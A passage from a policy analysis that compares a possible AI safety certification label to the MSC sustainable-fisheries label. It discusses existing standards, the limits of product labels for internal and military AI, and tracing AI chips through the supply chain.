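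Some forms of certification already exist. Under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in 2023, independent auditors can certify that an organisation has sound procedures for managing its AI systems, but not that any particular model is safe. The EU's AI Act provides for a CE mark, the mark found on toys and electrical goods, on AI systems used for high-risk purposes such as sorting job applications. In most of these cases, the company supplying the system does the assessment itself.

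Unlike either scheme, the MSC label depends on the condition of a whole fish stock. A comparable AI label would depend on whether developers worldwide were collectively keeping the risk low. A careful company would then lose its label because of a reckless competitor, or because governments had failed to agree, much as crews who kept to their quotas lost theirs.

A label that depended only on a company's own conduct would be fairer. An AI developer could earn it by improving its testing, much as the Scottish haddock fleet regained its label by keeping out of protected areas. But such a label would not limit a country's use of computing power, and would add little pressure on governments to reach an agreement.

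Product labels also come too late to prevent some of the risk. Landed fish do no further harm to the stock, but an AI company can use a dangerous model internally without selling it to anyone. Government military projects have no outside customers to lose, and the AI Act does not apply to systems built solely for military or national security purposes.

These differences suggest that a safety label would do even less to bind governments than the MSC label, which has not brought the mackerel states to a complete agreement. Commercial pressure over an AI label has perhaps a one-in-ten chance of leading a major power to accept a limit it had previously refused. That estimate would be too low if a government signed such a limit after its companies lost large contracts for lack of certification.

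Certification could be more useful further up the supply chain. Avellar and Grunewald compare tracing chips through shipping records to how certifiers of sustainable commodities follow a product from one company to the next. Independent auditors could trace chips this way, but the US has no system for accrediting them. BIS's budget is also too small for its task, and even the $450 million the Trump administration has requested for 2027 would not be enough.

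Checking paperwork alone would not be enough. Avellar and Grunewald rate its effectiveness as low. Under US rules, Nvidia and the companies that build its chips into servers are generally not liable for what resellers do with the chips, unless they know that a reseller plans to send them somewhere illegal.

Governments could give certification more force by barring chipmakers from selling to uncertified data centres. A single supermarket that stopped buying mackerel had little effect on the fleets, but nearly every advanced AI developer depends on the same few chip suppliers. The governments where those suppliers operate would have to enforce the rule together, and it would constrain Chinese developers only while they needed foreign chips.
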